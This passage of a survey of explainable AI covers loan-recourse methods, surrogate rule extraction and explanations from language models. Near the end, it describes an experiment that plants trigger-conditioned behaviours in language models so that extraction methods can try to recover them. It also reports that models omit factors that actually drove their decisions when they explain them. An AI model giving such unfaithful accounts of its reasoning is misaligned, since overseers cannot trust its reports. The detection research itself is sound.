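where x is the original input, f is the model's output, y′ is the output the person wants and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises moving far from the original. The number λ sets how much the first matters relative to the second.

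For applicant 100, let y′ be 0.5, let the entries take values between 0 and 1, and let d be the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 10, the best compromise raises both L and the score to 0.4, so the model still refuses her. With λ = 100, L rises to 0.58 and the score to 0.49. The search must increase λ until the score is close enough to the target, by which point L is about 0.6.

An entry of 0.6 is not a valid answer on a form that asks whether debt is low. Rounding it up to 1 gives row 110, which the model approves. In larger problems, however, rounding can undo the approval or make the change bigger than necessary.

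The choice of distance also affects the advice. Minimising the sum of absolute changes puts the whole change on debt, because debt raises the score most per unit. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance penalises one large change more than two smaller ones, so minimising it spreads the change, giving L = 0.52 and J = 0.21. The sum is better for someone who wants to change as few things as possible.

### Ways to search

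*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) sorts recourse methods into six families. Gradient methods follow the slope of the formula above. They are fast and work on large neural networks, but they need the model's weights and can produce inputs unlike any real person. On images, the same kind of search can flip the decision with changes too small to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples.

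Constraint solvers take the model, the permitted changes and the measure to minimize, all written as equations or logical conditions. They can return a counterfactual with a proof that no other permitted one scores lower on that measure. For a decision tree, a program can instead read the conditions along each path that ends in approval. Solvers suit small models with strict rules about what may change, but their running time can grow exponentially with model size.

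Another approach first trains a network to compress each applicant's data into a few numbers and to reconstruct the data from them. It then searches for counterfactuals among the compressed versions (the latent space), which steers the search towards realistic applicants. The counterfactuals can only be as good as the compression, and yes-or-no features are hard to reconstruct.

Heuristic search needs only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, for example, tries random points at increasing distances from the input until one gets a different decision. This approach works on forests of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and outsiders can use it without the model's weights. However, it can take many queries and may not find the nearest counterfactual.

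Some methods search real cases, starting from people in the training data who already got the decision the applicant wants. FACE connects similar people into a graph and looks for a path from the applicant to someone the model approves. The results are realistic because they are real cases, but the method works poorly where the data is sparse. The last family of methods fits a simple surrogate model around the applicant, as LIME does, and searches the surrogate instead of the original model. The changes found this way work only if the surrogate matches the original model near the applicant.

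### Measuring the answers

For N people with original inputs xᵢ and counterfactuals x′ᵢ, Ahmed and colleagues compute

- validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*], the share who get the wanted decision y*
- proximity = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₂, the average straight-line distance moved
- sparsity = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖₀, the average number of features changed
- plausibility = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − zᵢⱼ‖₂, the average distance from a counterfactual to its k nearest neighbours zᵢⱼ in the training data

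Lower is better for all of these except validity. Applicant 100 has three obvious options.

| Advice | New row | Score | Valid | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a stable job | 101 | 0.4 | no | 1 | 1 |
| Lower the debt | 110 | 0.7 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do both | 111 | 0.9 | yes | 2 | 1.41 |

Lowering the debt is valid and minimal. Changing the job as well is still valid, but unnecessary. The first two rows have the same distance and sparsity, so those measures aren't useful until we know which advice is valid.

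The plausibility formula measures whether the proposed person resembles other applicants, regardless of the lender's decisions about them, so a counterfactual surrounded by refused applicants can still score well. Altmeyer and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance only to examples from the wanted class.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the change. Actionability is expressed more as constraints than as a score, since some features cannot change, others can only increase, and others have limits. A gradient search can enforce these constraints by setting the gradient to zero for any forbidden change. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) gives an example from German credit data, where the unconstrained search produced a counterfactual that changed the applicant's age. With age fixed and a penalty on the number of changes, the search produced one with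 a smaller loan over a shorter period.

Diversity matters when there is more than one good answer. Applicant 000 has neither high income, low debt nor a stable job, and no single change gets her the loan. She has two minimal answers, 110 (raise income and lower debt) and 011 (lower debt and find a stable job). Which one is easier depends on her life, and the lender doesn't know that. A common measure of diversity for m valid answers c is their average distance from each other,

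2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖₁ over all pairs i < j

which is 2 here, because the answers differ in income and job.

More diverse counterfactuals are usually farther from the original input. Ahmed and colleagues generated five counterfactuals per applicant for a neural network trained on German credit data. Those from DiCE were on average 1.07 apart in straight-line distance and 1.10 from the applicant, while those from a method called Diverse Dist were 0.26 apart and 0.23 from the applicant.

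### Comparing 27 methods

Recourse Bench runs 27 methods on four datasets and four kinds of model, in about 200 compatible combinations. It tests each combination on up to 50 people whom the model turned down. These results are for one method from each of five families, plus ROAR, a gradient method designed to withstand retraining. The model used here is a neural network that predicts credit default from 20 columns of data.

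| Method | Searches by | Valid | Columns changed | Distance | Plausibility | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | gradient | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 37.7 |
| CEMSP | constraints | 100% | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| CFVAE | latent space | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Growing Spheres | heuristic | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 |
| FACE | real cases | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
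| ROAR | gradient, robust | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 60.8 |

The average distances appear to include only successful searches, which may partly explain why Wachter's looks excellent. The method failed for 15 of the 50 applicants, who may well have been the furthest from approval. Because a method can improve its average distance by failing on hard cases, the distance column should be read together with validity.

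Ahmed and colleagues' results are mixed on whether changing few features makes a counterfactual less plausible, although they conclude that it often does. In the table, ROAR changes the most columns and has the worst plausibility, but CFVAE changes many and has the best. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, Wachter changed one column of the linear model's input and scored 0.027, while ROAR changed all seven and scored 0.430.

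Another problem with ROAR's results is that, on the Adult census data, it changed all 51 columns of the linear model's input. Each category in that dataset, such as an occupation, has its own 0-or-1 column, so moving someone from one occupation to another should change exactly two columns. A result that changes every column must include fractions of occupations, like the debt entry of 0.6 above, so nobody could follow it without further processing.

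Results on simple models often don't carry over to complex ones. On COMPAS, CFVAE produced valid counterfactuals for everyone with the linear model but for only 38% with the neural network, and the validity of a surrogate method called LARR fell from 100% to zero. Most methods ran with their original settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

The benchmark also checks whether each method performs as originally reported. For 15 methods, the logs record how many published numbers were reproduced to within 15% of the original value. In total, 517 of 725 were, or 71%. All 32 numbers for CFVAE matched, compared with 36 of 72 for ROAR and 57 of 132 for Diverse Dist. For the other 12 methods, including Wachter, FACE and DiCE, the checks were mostly small tests of whether the mechanism works. Only three methods had every tested numerical claim marked as verified.

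### When the lender retrains

Advice that barely crosses the approval threshold can easily stop working when the lender updates its model. Suppose retraining reduces the loan model's interaction term from 0.3IL to 0.08IL. Row 110 now scores 0.48, so an applicant who followed the minimal advice and paid off her debt is refused again. Row 111, which adds the job, scores 0.68, so the longer advice still works, even though the job was unnecessary under the old model.

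ROAR builds in such protection by preparing for the worst change within a limit. It looks for the x′ that minimises

max over θ with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ α of [ loss(f_θ(x′), approve) + λ d(x, x′) ]

where θ₀ stands for the current weights and α for how far they may move. The bracketed quantity is the "price" of the advice. ROAR improves its answer step by step with gradients, and nothing guarantees that it finds the best one.

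*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) offers a method with such a guarantee for linear models and for models like logistic regression, which convert a linear score into a probability. When α limits the total size of the weight changes, the worst change alters a single weight by the full α. With d features there are only 2d such changes (each weight up or down), so the algorithm solves one manageable problem for each and keeps the solution with the lowest objective value. On German credit data with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the average objective value was 0.85, compared with 1.03 for ROAR under the same limit.

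The paper states its guarantee for a range of ways to measure weight changes, but the argument seems to work only when α limits the sum of the changes. If α limits the straight-line distance instead, spreading the change over several weights can do more damage than changing one. The paper also reports lower prices than an earlier optimal method that lets every weight move by up to α at once. That method protects against many more possible models, so some of the reduction comes from protecting against fewer models.

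Ahmed and colleagues tested seven robust methods on German credit data. They found advice for applicants using a neural network trained on one dataset, then checked it on a network trained on a related dataset, which represented future data. The share of applicants whose advice worked on both networks ranged from 34% for PROBE to 100% for LARR, which failed completely on COMPAS. ROAR reached 68%.

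### Equally accurate models

Some models within a limit on how far the weights can move fit the data so badly that no lender would use them. A lender is more likely to switch to a different model that is just as accurate. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set.

Turbal and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid around the current weights θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data pins the weights down and wide where it does not. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in it gives to x′ is

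θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where ε is how much worse than the best model a model's fit may be, and H, the Hessian, records how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move. The method, ElliCE, finds the nearest x′ for which this worst score still reaches the threshold. That advice is valid for every model in the ellipsoid. It is also unique, and a small change in the applicant's data never moves the advice by more than the same distance.

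For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer, and only one of these guarantees, validity, still holds for the applicant's actual features. The full set of equally accurate networks is also larger than the ellipsoid, so Turbal and colleagues tested the advice on networks they obtained in other ways.

A test on FICO credit data compared ElliCE with T:Rex, which looks for points where the model's output is stable. When the network was retrained with different random seeds, all of ElliCE's advice and 83% of T:Rex's remained valid for every new network, at average distances of 3.53 and 3.12. When the weights were deliberately perturbed while keeping the fit close to the original, all of ElliCE's advice remained valid and none of T:Rex's did, but ElliCE's average distance was 5.06, compared with 2.77 for T:Rex. For linear models, the distance provably always grows with ε, so an applicant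 has to make a larger change to guard against models the lender may never use.

The alternative is to list the models that might be used. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows the list to mix linear models, neural networks and decision trees. In each round, its algorithm, ORPM, finds the best advice within a budget for a weighted mix of the models, then gives more weight to the models that score that advice badly. With n models and losses between 0 and 1, the result after T rounds is within 2√(ln n / T) of the best possible, plus the average error of the searches.

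This guarantee is limited, since its first part is still about 0.11 with 24 models and 1,000 rounds. It also requires searches that are proven to come close to the best answer, and the local search for neural networks has no such proof. Unless the problem is convex (roughly, free of false minima), the general guarantee covers a random choice among the T answers, not a single piece of advice. In practice, 200 rounds were nearly always as good as 1,000, except on one dataset.

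Jabbari also measured how much harder it is to find advice that works for every model than for just one. With 24 linear models of German credit data and a budget of 2, an applicant could get approved by a single model in 92.5% of cases on average. In 64.4% of cases, the applicant could get approved by every model if given different advice for each. A single piece of advice could work for all the models in 57.2% of cases, and ORPM found it in 57.1%. With a budget of 5, which allows more effort, ORPM succeeded in 99.7% of cases.

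ORPM's advice is less reliable for models missing from the list. On COMPAS with a budget of 5, its advice worked for all the listed models in 94% of cases and for all of 50 new models in 72.5%. ElliCE's rates were 76.5% and 89.5%. On another credit dataset, ORPM fell from 100% on the listed models to zero on the new ones, while ElliCE stayed at 99%. ElliCE had an advantage because the new models came from the ellipsoid it is designed for, but ORPM still did at least as well on four of the six datasets. A lender has reason to use ORPM if it knows the candidate models, and more reason to consider ElliCE if it expects unknown replacements.

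A lender can also run several models at once. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, describe a bank with three models, two of which refuse an applicant. A majority vote would refuse her, but a counterfactual that reverses one model's refusal may not reverse the other's. Their method chooses the decision and the counterfactuals together. It treats models and counterfactuals as arguments that support or attack each other, and looks for a set that is free of conflict and counters every attack from outside the set. The bank can also favour some models, such as the fairer ones.

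### Advice that changes the score but not the prospects

The model's approval of applicant 100 is only a prediction that she will repay. Suppose she lowers the debt on her form by moving it to an account the bank cannot see. Her form now matches row 110 and she gets the loan, but her chance of repaying hasn't changed. If many people do this, applicants with apparently low debt will default more often, and the bank's next model will give low debt less weight. The advice itself could have caused the fall from 0.7 to 0.48.

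*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) argues that such advice is neither meaningful nor robust, and proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. Under certain assumptions, acting only on features that cause the outcome can achieve this. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) requires the advice to lead to real improvement, and designs the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act. Real improvement then also leads to acceptance, provided the causal knowledge is correct.

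Causal recourse also changes which advice counts as valid. If a steady wage would let applicant 100 pay down her debt within a year, "get a stable job" moves her to row 111, which scores 0.9. The simple search rejects that advice because it tests row 101, where her debt is unchanged.

Lenders rarely have the true equations for how an applicant's features affect one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that nobody can guarantee recourse without these equations, so its methods look for actions with a high probability of success. One method needs only a graph of which features affect which, and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant.

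Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model as well as the advice. For a linear model with weights w, they derive the recommended action

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gₓw

where C holds the costs of changing each feature, Gₓ describes how a change in one feature carries over to others, and κ sets how strongly people respond. This action trades off the predicted score against effort, so it can still include gaming. The remedy is to retrain on data that shows how people's features and true outcomes change after they follow the advice, and to repeat until retraining gives the same model again. A feature that people can change without improving their outcome should then lose influence.

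In simulations on two credit datasets, a model trained without regard to people's responses did increasingly worse than the stable one as κ grew. The evidence is limited because the simulations assumed a known causal graph and used outcomes calculated with a logistic regression for one dataset, which covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The proof that retraining settles covers only κ below about 10⁻⁸, although retraining often settled at much larger values. On the other dataset, one version of retraining did not settle when κ was 5 or more.

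### Training a classifier for better counterfactuals

All the searches above have to work with whatever the model has learned. If it approves unrealistic applicants, the nearest counterfactual may be one of them. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore generate counterfactuals during training and use them to correct the model. Their objective is

classification loss + λ₁ × divergence + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ × size penalty

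The divergence term compares a finished counterfactual with a real example of its target class. Training raises the model's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual, until the two are hard to tell apart. The adversarial term uses counterfactuals from early in the search, when they have barely changed, and trains the model to keep its original answer for them. The last term keeps the scores in the divergence term from growing too large.

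To protect a feature such as age, the method copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing the two. The age difference then adds nothing to the divergence, so the model has to make the counterfactual realistic through other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes linear classifiers relatively less sensitive to the protected feature if the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in every class.

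These are their results for neural networks on the four tabular datasets of real people or homes, compared with ordinary training. The cost column shows how much the distance to a valid counterfactual changes when age is fixed.

| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.2% (not significant) | 4% (not significant) |
| California housing | 11% | 44% |
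| Credit card default | 10% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 66% |

By this measure, plausibility improved modestly on three of the four. The recommended changes became 18% larger on the credit card data, which Altmeyer and colleagues attribute to realistic applicants being further from the original one. For images of handwritten digits, the changes grew by 35%. Some of the smaller changes found under ordinary training were adversarial examples, so larger changes are not always worse.

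The result for Give Me Some Credit is harder to interpret. Advice that left age unchanged required much smaller changes to other features, as intended, yet the model's median sensitivity to age, measured with integrated gradients, rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Such attributions have limits, so rerunning both models with only the ages changed would be a more direct check.

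## Extracting rules

A counterfactual shows applicant 100 what would have got her the loan, but little about how the model treats other applicants. A rule can cover many applicants at once. To get rules for a whole model, researchers usually fit a global surrogate, which imitates the model on all inputs rather than only around one input, as LIME's surrogate does.

### Fitting a tree to the model's outputs

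The first step is to run the model on a set of inputs and use its own outputs as the labels. The labels must come from the model, because a tree fitted to records of who repaid would describe borrowers instead. The next step is to fit a decision tree or a set of rules to those labels, then compare the surrogate with the model on held-out inputs, which played no part in the fitting:

fidelity = held-out inputs on which the two agree / all held-out inputs

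The last step is pruning, which removes branches that add little fidelity.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each path from the first test to a final decision (a leaf) is a rule. For the loan model, the best first test is debt, because the model refuses all four applicants whose debt is not low. A tree that stops there gives the rule "approve if debt is low". It matches the model on seven of the eight rows, a fidelity of 7/8, and is wrong only on 010, whose only advantage is low debt. Testing income for the low-debt applicants, and then job stability for those without a high income, gives the exact rule "approve if debt is low and either income is high or the job is stable".

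The income question alone doesn't raise fidelity, because it leaves 010 and 011 in the same leaf and the tree must get one of them wrong. An algorithm that stopped at the first question that didn't raise fidelity would never reach the exact rule, which is a good reason to grow the tree first and prune it afterwards.

Fidelity can also vary between leaves. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the original model makes the same decision there. In the one-question tree, it is 1 for applicants whose debt is not low and 0.75 for the rest. Applicant 100 can therefore rely on her rule even though the tree does not match the model for every applicant.

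### Asking the model for more examples

Each question in a tree splits the data, so questions near the bottom are chosen using few examples. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik describe TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that addresses this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path so far and having the network label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question.

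TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. After the debt question, this is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for high debt and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for low debt, so the low-debt leaf comes next. TREPAN can also ask whether at least m of n conditions hold. "At least one of high income and a stable job" would complete the loan tree in a single further question.

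On four datasets, with at most 15 questions per tree, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8%, against 71.0% for a standard algorithm. However, TREPAN generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, constrained only by the conditions on the path, so some of its queries may describe people who could not exist, much as deletion tests produce images unlike any real scan.

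### More rules or better ones

For the loan model, two rules give a fidelity of 7/8 and four rules (the leaves of the full tree) give 1. When two methods describe inputs differently, the one with more rules does not always have higher fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules from a network that sorts scientific papers by topic. The network uses the words in each paper and in papers up to two citation links away. For each paper, the method finds a minimal set of words that keeps the network's decision the same, whichever of the other words are removed. It then fits one tree to these sets.

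| Dataset | Their method | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% fidelity, 77 rules | 78.6% fidelity, 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5% fidelity, 72 rules | 76.6% fidelity, 445 rules |

Both methods had the same limit on tree depth. The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is, because the method selects the words using the network's decision, so they already carry information about the answer. Applying the rules to a new paper also requires running the network first. The 77 rules, averaging eight conditions each, are still a lot to read, although the ten broadest cover about 80% of the papers in Cora.

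### Rules that add up

The rules in a tree exclude one another, since each input reaches exactly one leaf. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, produces overlapping rules with weights. As Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, explains, it grows many trees, collects their paths as candidate rules, and records in a table X whether each rule applies (1) or not (0) to each input. It then chooses weights w that minimise

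½ ‖v − Xw‖² + α Σ |wⱼ|

where v holds the model's outputs. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger α leaves fewer rules.

The loan formula already has this form, because each term after the starting 0.2 is a rule with a weight. None of these rules applies to applicant 100, so her score stays at 0.2. Weighted rules can reproduce scores as well as decisions, but the reader has to add up the weights.

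### Anchors

An anchor is a rule for a single decision. It consists of conditions that are true of the applicant and that almost guarantee the same decision for anyone else who meets them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measure two properties of such a rule A:

- precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z)
- coverage = P(A holds for z)

Here f is the model, x is the input to explain and z is a random variation of x. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a target precision with high confidence. The target was 95% in the experiments.

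The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It estimates their precision by running the model on random variations, with more runs for candidates that are hard to tell apart. For applicant 100, with all eight rows equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 5/8. As before, holding her debt fixed guarantees a refusal, so her anchor is "if debt is high, refuse", which has precision 1 and covers half the cases. She can conclude from it that she won't get the loan while her debt is high, but not that low debt would be enough, because the rule doesn't cover anyone with low debt.

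On three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model for each, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, but the average anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of test cases. For one lending model, a credit score of 649 or below was enough to predict a bad loan. Another anchor exposed a fault in a system that answers questions about photographs. For one picture, the word "What" was enough to get the answer "dog", even for "What floor is featured in this picture?".

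Anchors work less well near the boundary between two decisions, where almost any change to the input can change the decision. In one example, a model predicted with a probability of 0.57 that a man earned over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and marital status. Two anchors can also predict different decisions for the same input, since neither has to be right every time. An anchor's precision and coverage both depend on how the method generates variations of the input.

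### The same rule on different applicants

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. "Approve if debt is low" fails only on 010, and "Approve if at least two of the three conditions hold" fails only on 101, so each rule's fidelity is 1 minus the share of applicants of the type it fails on. Suppose one branch serves many students with no debt, low incomes and no stable job (010), while another serves many well-paid employees with large mortgages (101). In the table, each group makes up 40% of its branch's applicants, and the other seven types share the remaining 60% equally.

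| Rule | All eight types equal | 40% are 010 | 40% are 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if debt is low | 87.5% | 60% | 91.4% |
| Approve if at least two conditions hold | 87.5% | 91.4% | 60% |
| Refuse everyone | 62.5% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Approve if debt is low and either income is high or the job is stable | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the student branch, a rule that refuses everyone matches the model's decisions better than the debt rule does, even though it contains no information about how the model decides. When one decision is much more common than the other, a rule's high fidelity should be compared with the fidelity of always giving the more common decision.

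The same problem arises with real data. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fits linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers, and measures fidelity as R², the share of the variation in a network's output that the surrogate reproduces. For a network trained on house prices in middle-income areas of California, fidelity was about 0.65 on similar areas but 0.289 on the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving less linearly there. A narrower range of predicted prices could also have contributed, because R² divides the surrogate's error by the variation in the network's output.

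### Faithful to the model, wrong about the task

A surrogate with high fidelity to a model may still predict the real outcome poorly. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on those costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67.

So the small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed mattered a lot for accuracy. The surrogate can still be used to describe the network, since an explanation of a model should reproduce the model's mistakes. But an insurer who read the surrogate's coefficients as facts about medical costs would have done better with the plain linear model. TREPAN's trees predicted better than trees learned directly from the data, so a surrogate can also be the better predictor, but its fidelity isn't enough to tell whether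 it is.

### Matching decisions without matching the procedure

High fidelity also doesn't show that the model follows the rule. Suppose the applicants with high incomes in a test sample are exactly the ones with stable jobs. "Approve if debt is low and income is high" and "approve if debt is low and the job is stable" would both match every decision in the sample, but they disagree on 110 and 011. Testing all eight rows shows that both rules are incomplete. But it can't distinguish the loan formula from a list of the three approved types of applicant, which would give the same eight decisions without calculating a score.

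Matching a model's outputs doesn't show that a rule uses the same features as the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) notes that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features. One further test is to keep only the model components that the rule names and check whether the rule still describes the model's decisions.

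If the test sample contains no 010 applicants, the rule "approve if debt is low" has perfect fidelity. The rule mentions only debt, so we keep the part of the formula that depends on debt alone, 0.2 + 0.2L, and delete the other terms. The highest score is then 0.4, so the model refuses everyone. The rule fails because every approval also depended on income or the job.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes this test among four criteria for a faithful surrogate. The models it studies receive a table of labelled and unlabelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. The surrogate's probabilities must have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's, and its decisions must agree with the model's well beyond chance. The surrogate must also hold under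 an intervention that preserves only the components it names.

The surrogates for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are short calculations, not if-then rules. TabPFNv2's surrogate is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention in one late layer. TabICLv2's surrogate averages the network's internal representations of each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. The vote met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and the averaging method met them on 43.

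The two networks are almost equally accurate, at 0.854 and 0.864, but their surrogates are not interchangeable. Applying the vote to TabICLv2 reduced accuracy to 0.470, and applying the averaging rule to TabPFNv2 reduced it to 0.523. In another test, giving every row equal attention in TabPFNv2's voting layer cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, so the attention pattern is necessary. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may also contribute when there are many classes. They present their surrogates as descriptions of behaviour, not complete accounts of the internal computation.

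### Recovering rules planted in language models

Rule extraction usually needs inputs arranged in columns, which text doesn't have. Sovrano therefore asked each language model to score thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they are. The model then wrote an explanation of each topic, and other programs scored the text for qualities such as length and readability. The extraction methods used only these scores.

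To create a known answer, Sovrano planted behaviours by adding instructions to the prompt only when a topic's scores met a condition. For example, uncommon but fairly positive topics triggered a longer explanation. The experiment used 14 pairs of a trigger and the quality it affected, in each of five older GPT and Llama models.

Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, modifies RuleFit by using Shapley values to steer the trees towards influential properties and by reducing the LASSO penalty for rules that use those properties. A method succeeded if its top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted trigger.

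| Type of trigger | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 40% | 67% |
| Two properties together | 32% | 72% |
| Includes separate ranges, such as scores of 1, 3 or 5 | 27% | 40% |
| All | 31% | 57% |

Plain decision trees recovered none of the exact triggers. Sovrano also checked whether the top rules applied to the same topics as the real triggers, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, even though RuleSHAP found the exact trigger nearly twice as often.

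Finding an unknown behaviour would be harder, because the planted triggers used the same 11 properties that the methods received. A trigger based on any other property could not have appeared in a rule. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor depends heavily on how they are ranked.

In a follow-up, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) try to connect rules to the network's internals. They replace single internal values with an average and look for those where the replacement changes whether the model gets an arithmetic problem right. For each such value, they fit a rule that predicts which problems are affected, with conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Across arithmetic and one other task, they found 1,749 such values in three small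 models, but only 399 had a rule that predicted their effect well on held-out cases (a correlation of at least 0.70).

### Rules for models that judge harmful content

Companies use language models to judge whether prompts are harmful, and a policy in plain language would help people check those judgements. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents CLoVE, which explains single decisions, and GloVE, which builds such a policy from those explanations. When one judge wrongly labelled "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful, CLoVE gave the explanation "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

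A second language model proposes concepts for and against the judge's decision. LIME identifies the words that influenced the judge, and another check discards concepts that those words don't support. GloVE then groups similar concepts from many explanations under broader labels, keeping a concept in a group only if it implies the label. This produces rules of the form "harmful if this concept is present, despite these others".

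Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to individual words. They measured how often each method's rules agreed with two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
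| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The high scores on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are less impressive because both consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels every request harmful would probably match a competent judge very well. GloVE's fidelity drops to 0.74 and 0.60 on XSTest, which is harder because it includes safe prompts that look dangerous.

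GELPE's slightly higher score for LlamaGuard on XSTest is also misleading. Its F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. F1 is low when rules miss most of the cases they should catch, so GELPE's rules apparently gave the more common answer nearly every time.

GloVE's rules were also hard for people to use. In a study with 18 employees of the researchers' organisation, those who saw GloVE's rules correctly predicted the judge's decisions on XSTest prompts 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's. The difference was not statistically significant.

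## Getting written explanations from a language model

Anyone who can query a language model can also ask for its reasons, without needing gradients, a surrogate or a search program. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same eight loan decisions. After the model refuses applicant 100, the bank can get a written reason in several ways, and some tie the text more closely to the cause of the refusal than others.

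### Before or after the decision

If the bank asks for a reason after the refusal, the model continues a text that already contains the application and the decision. Any reason that fits both can read well, so "no stable job" can sound as plausible as "high debt", whichever one led to the refusal. Recent models still leave out factors that affected their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases.

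The bank can also ask the model to reason before it answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer. The decision can then depend on the text, but Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change the prediction. If the bank normally runs its model without written reasoning and reruns applicant 100 to get some, the text comes from the second run. Even if both runs refuse her, their reasons may differ.

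### Imitating human explanations

Before models could write reasons on request, researchers trained them to imitate reasons written by people. Camburu and colleagues published an influential dataset for this, e-SNLI, in 2018. Each example has two sentences, a label and an annotator's explanation of the label. The label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

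Training on these explanations rewards a model for giving the reason an annotator would give, without comparing that reason with how the model chose the label. A model that learned to treat the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction could still produce a sensible explanation about the meaning of the two sentences.

Models that learned from human text in general may have a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1 to 70 billion weights to pick out the parts of the input that led to their answers. The selections largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. Randl and colleagues call these selections the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

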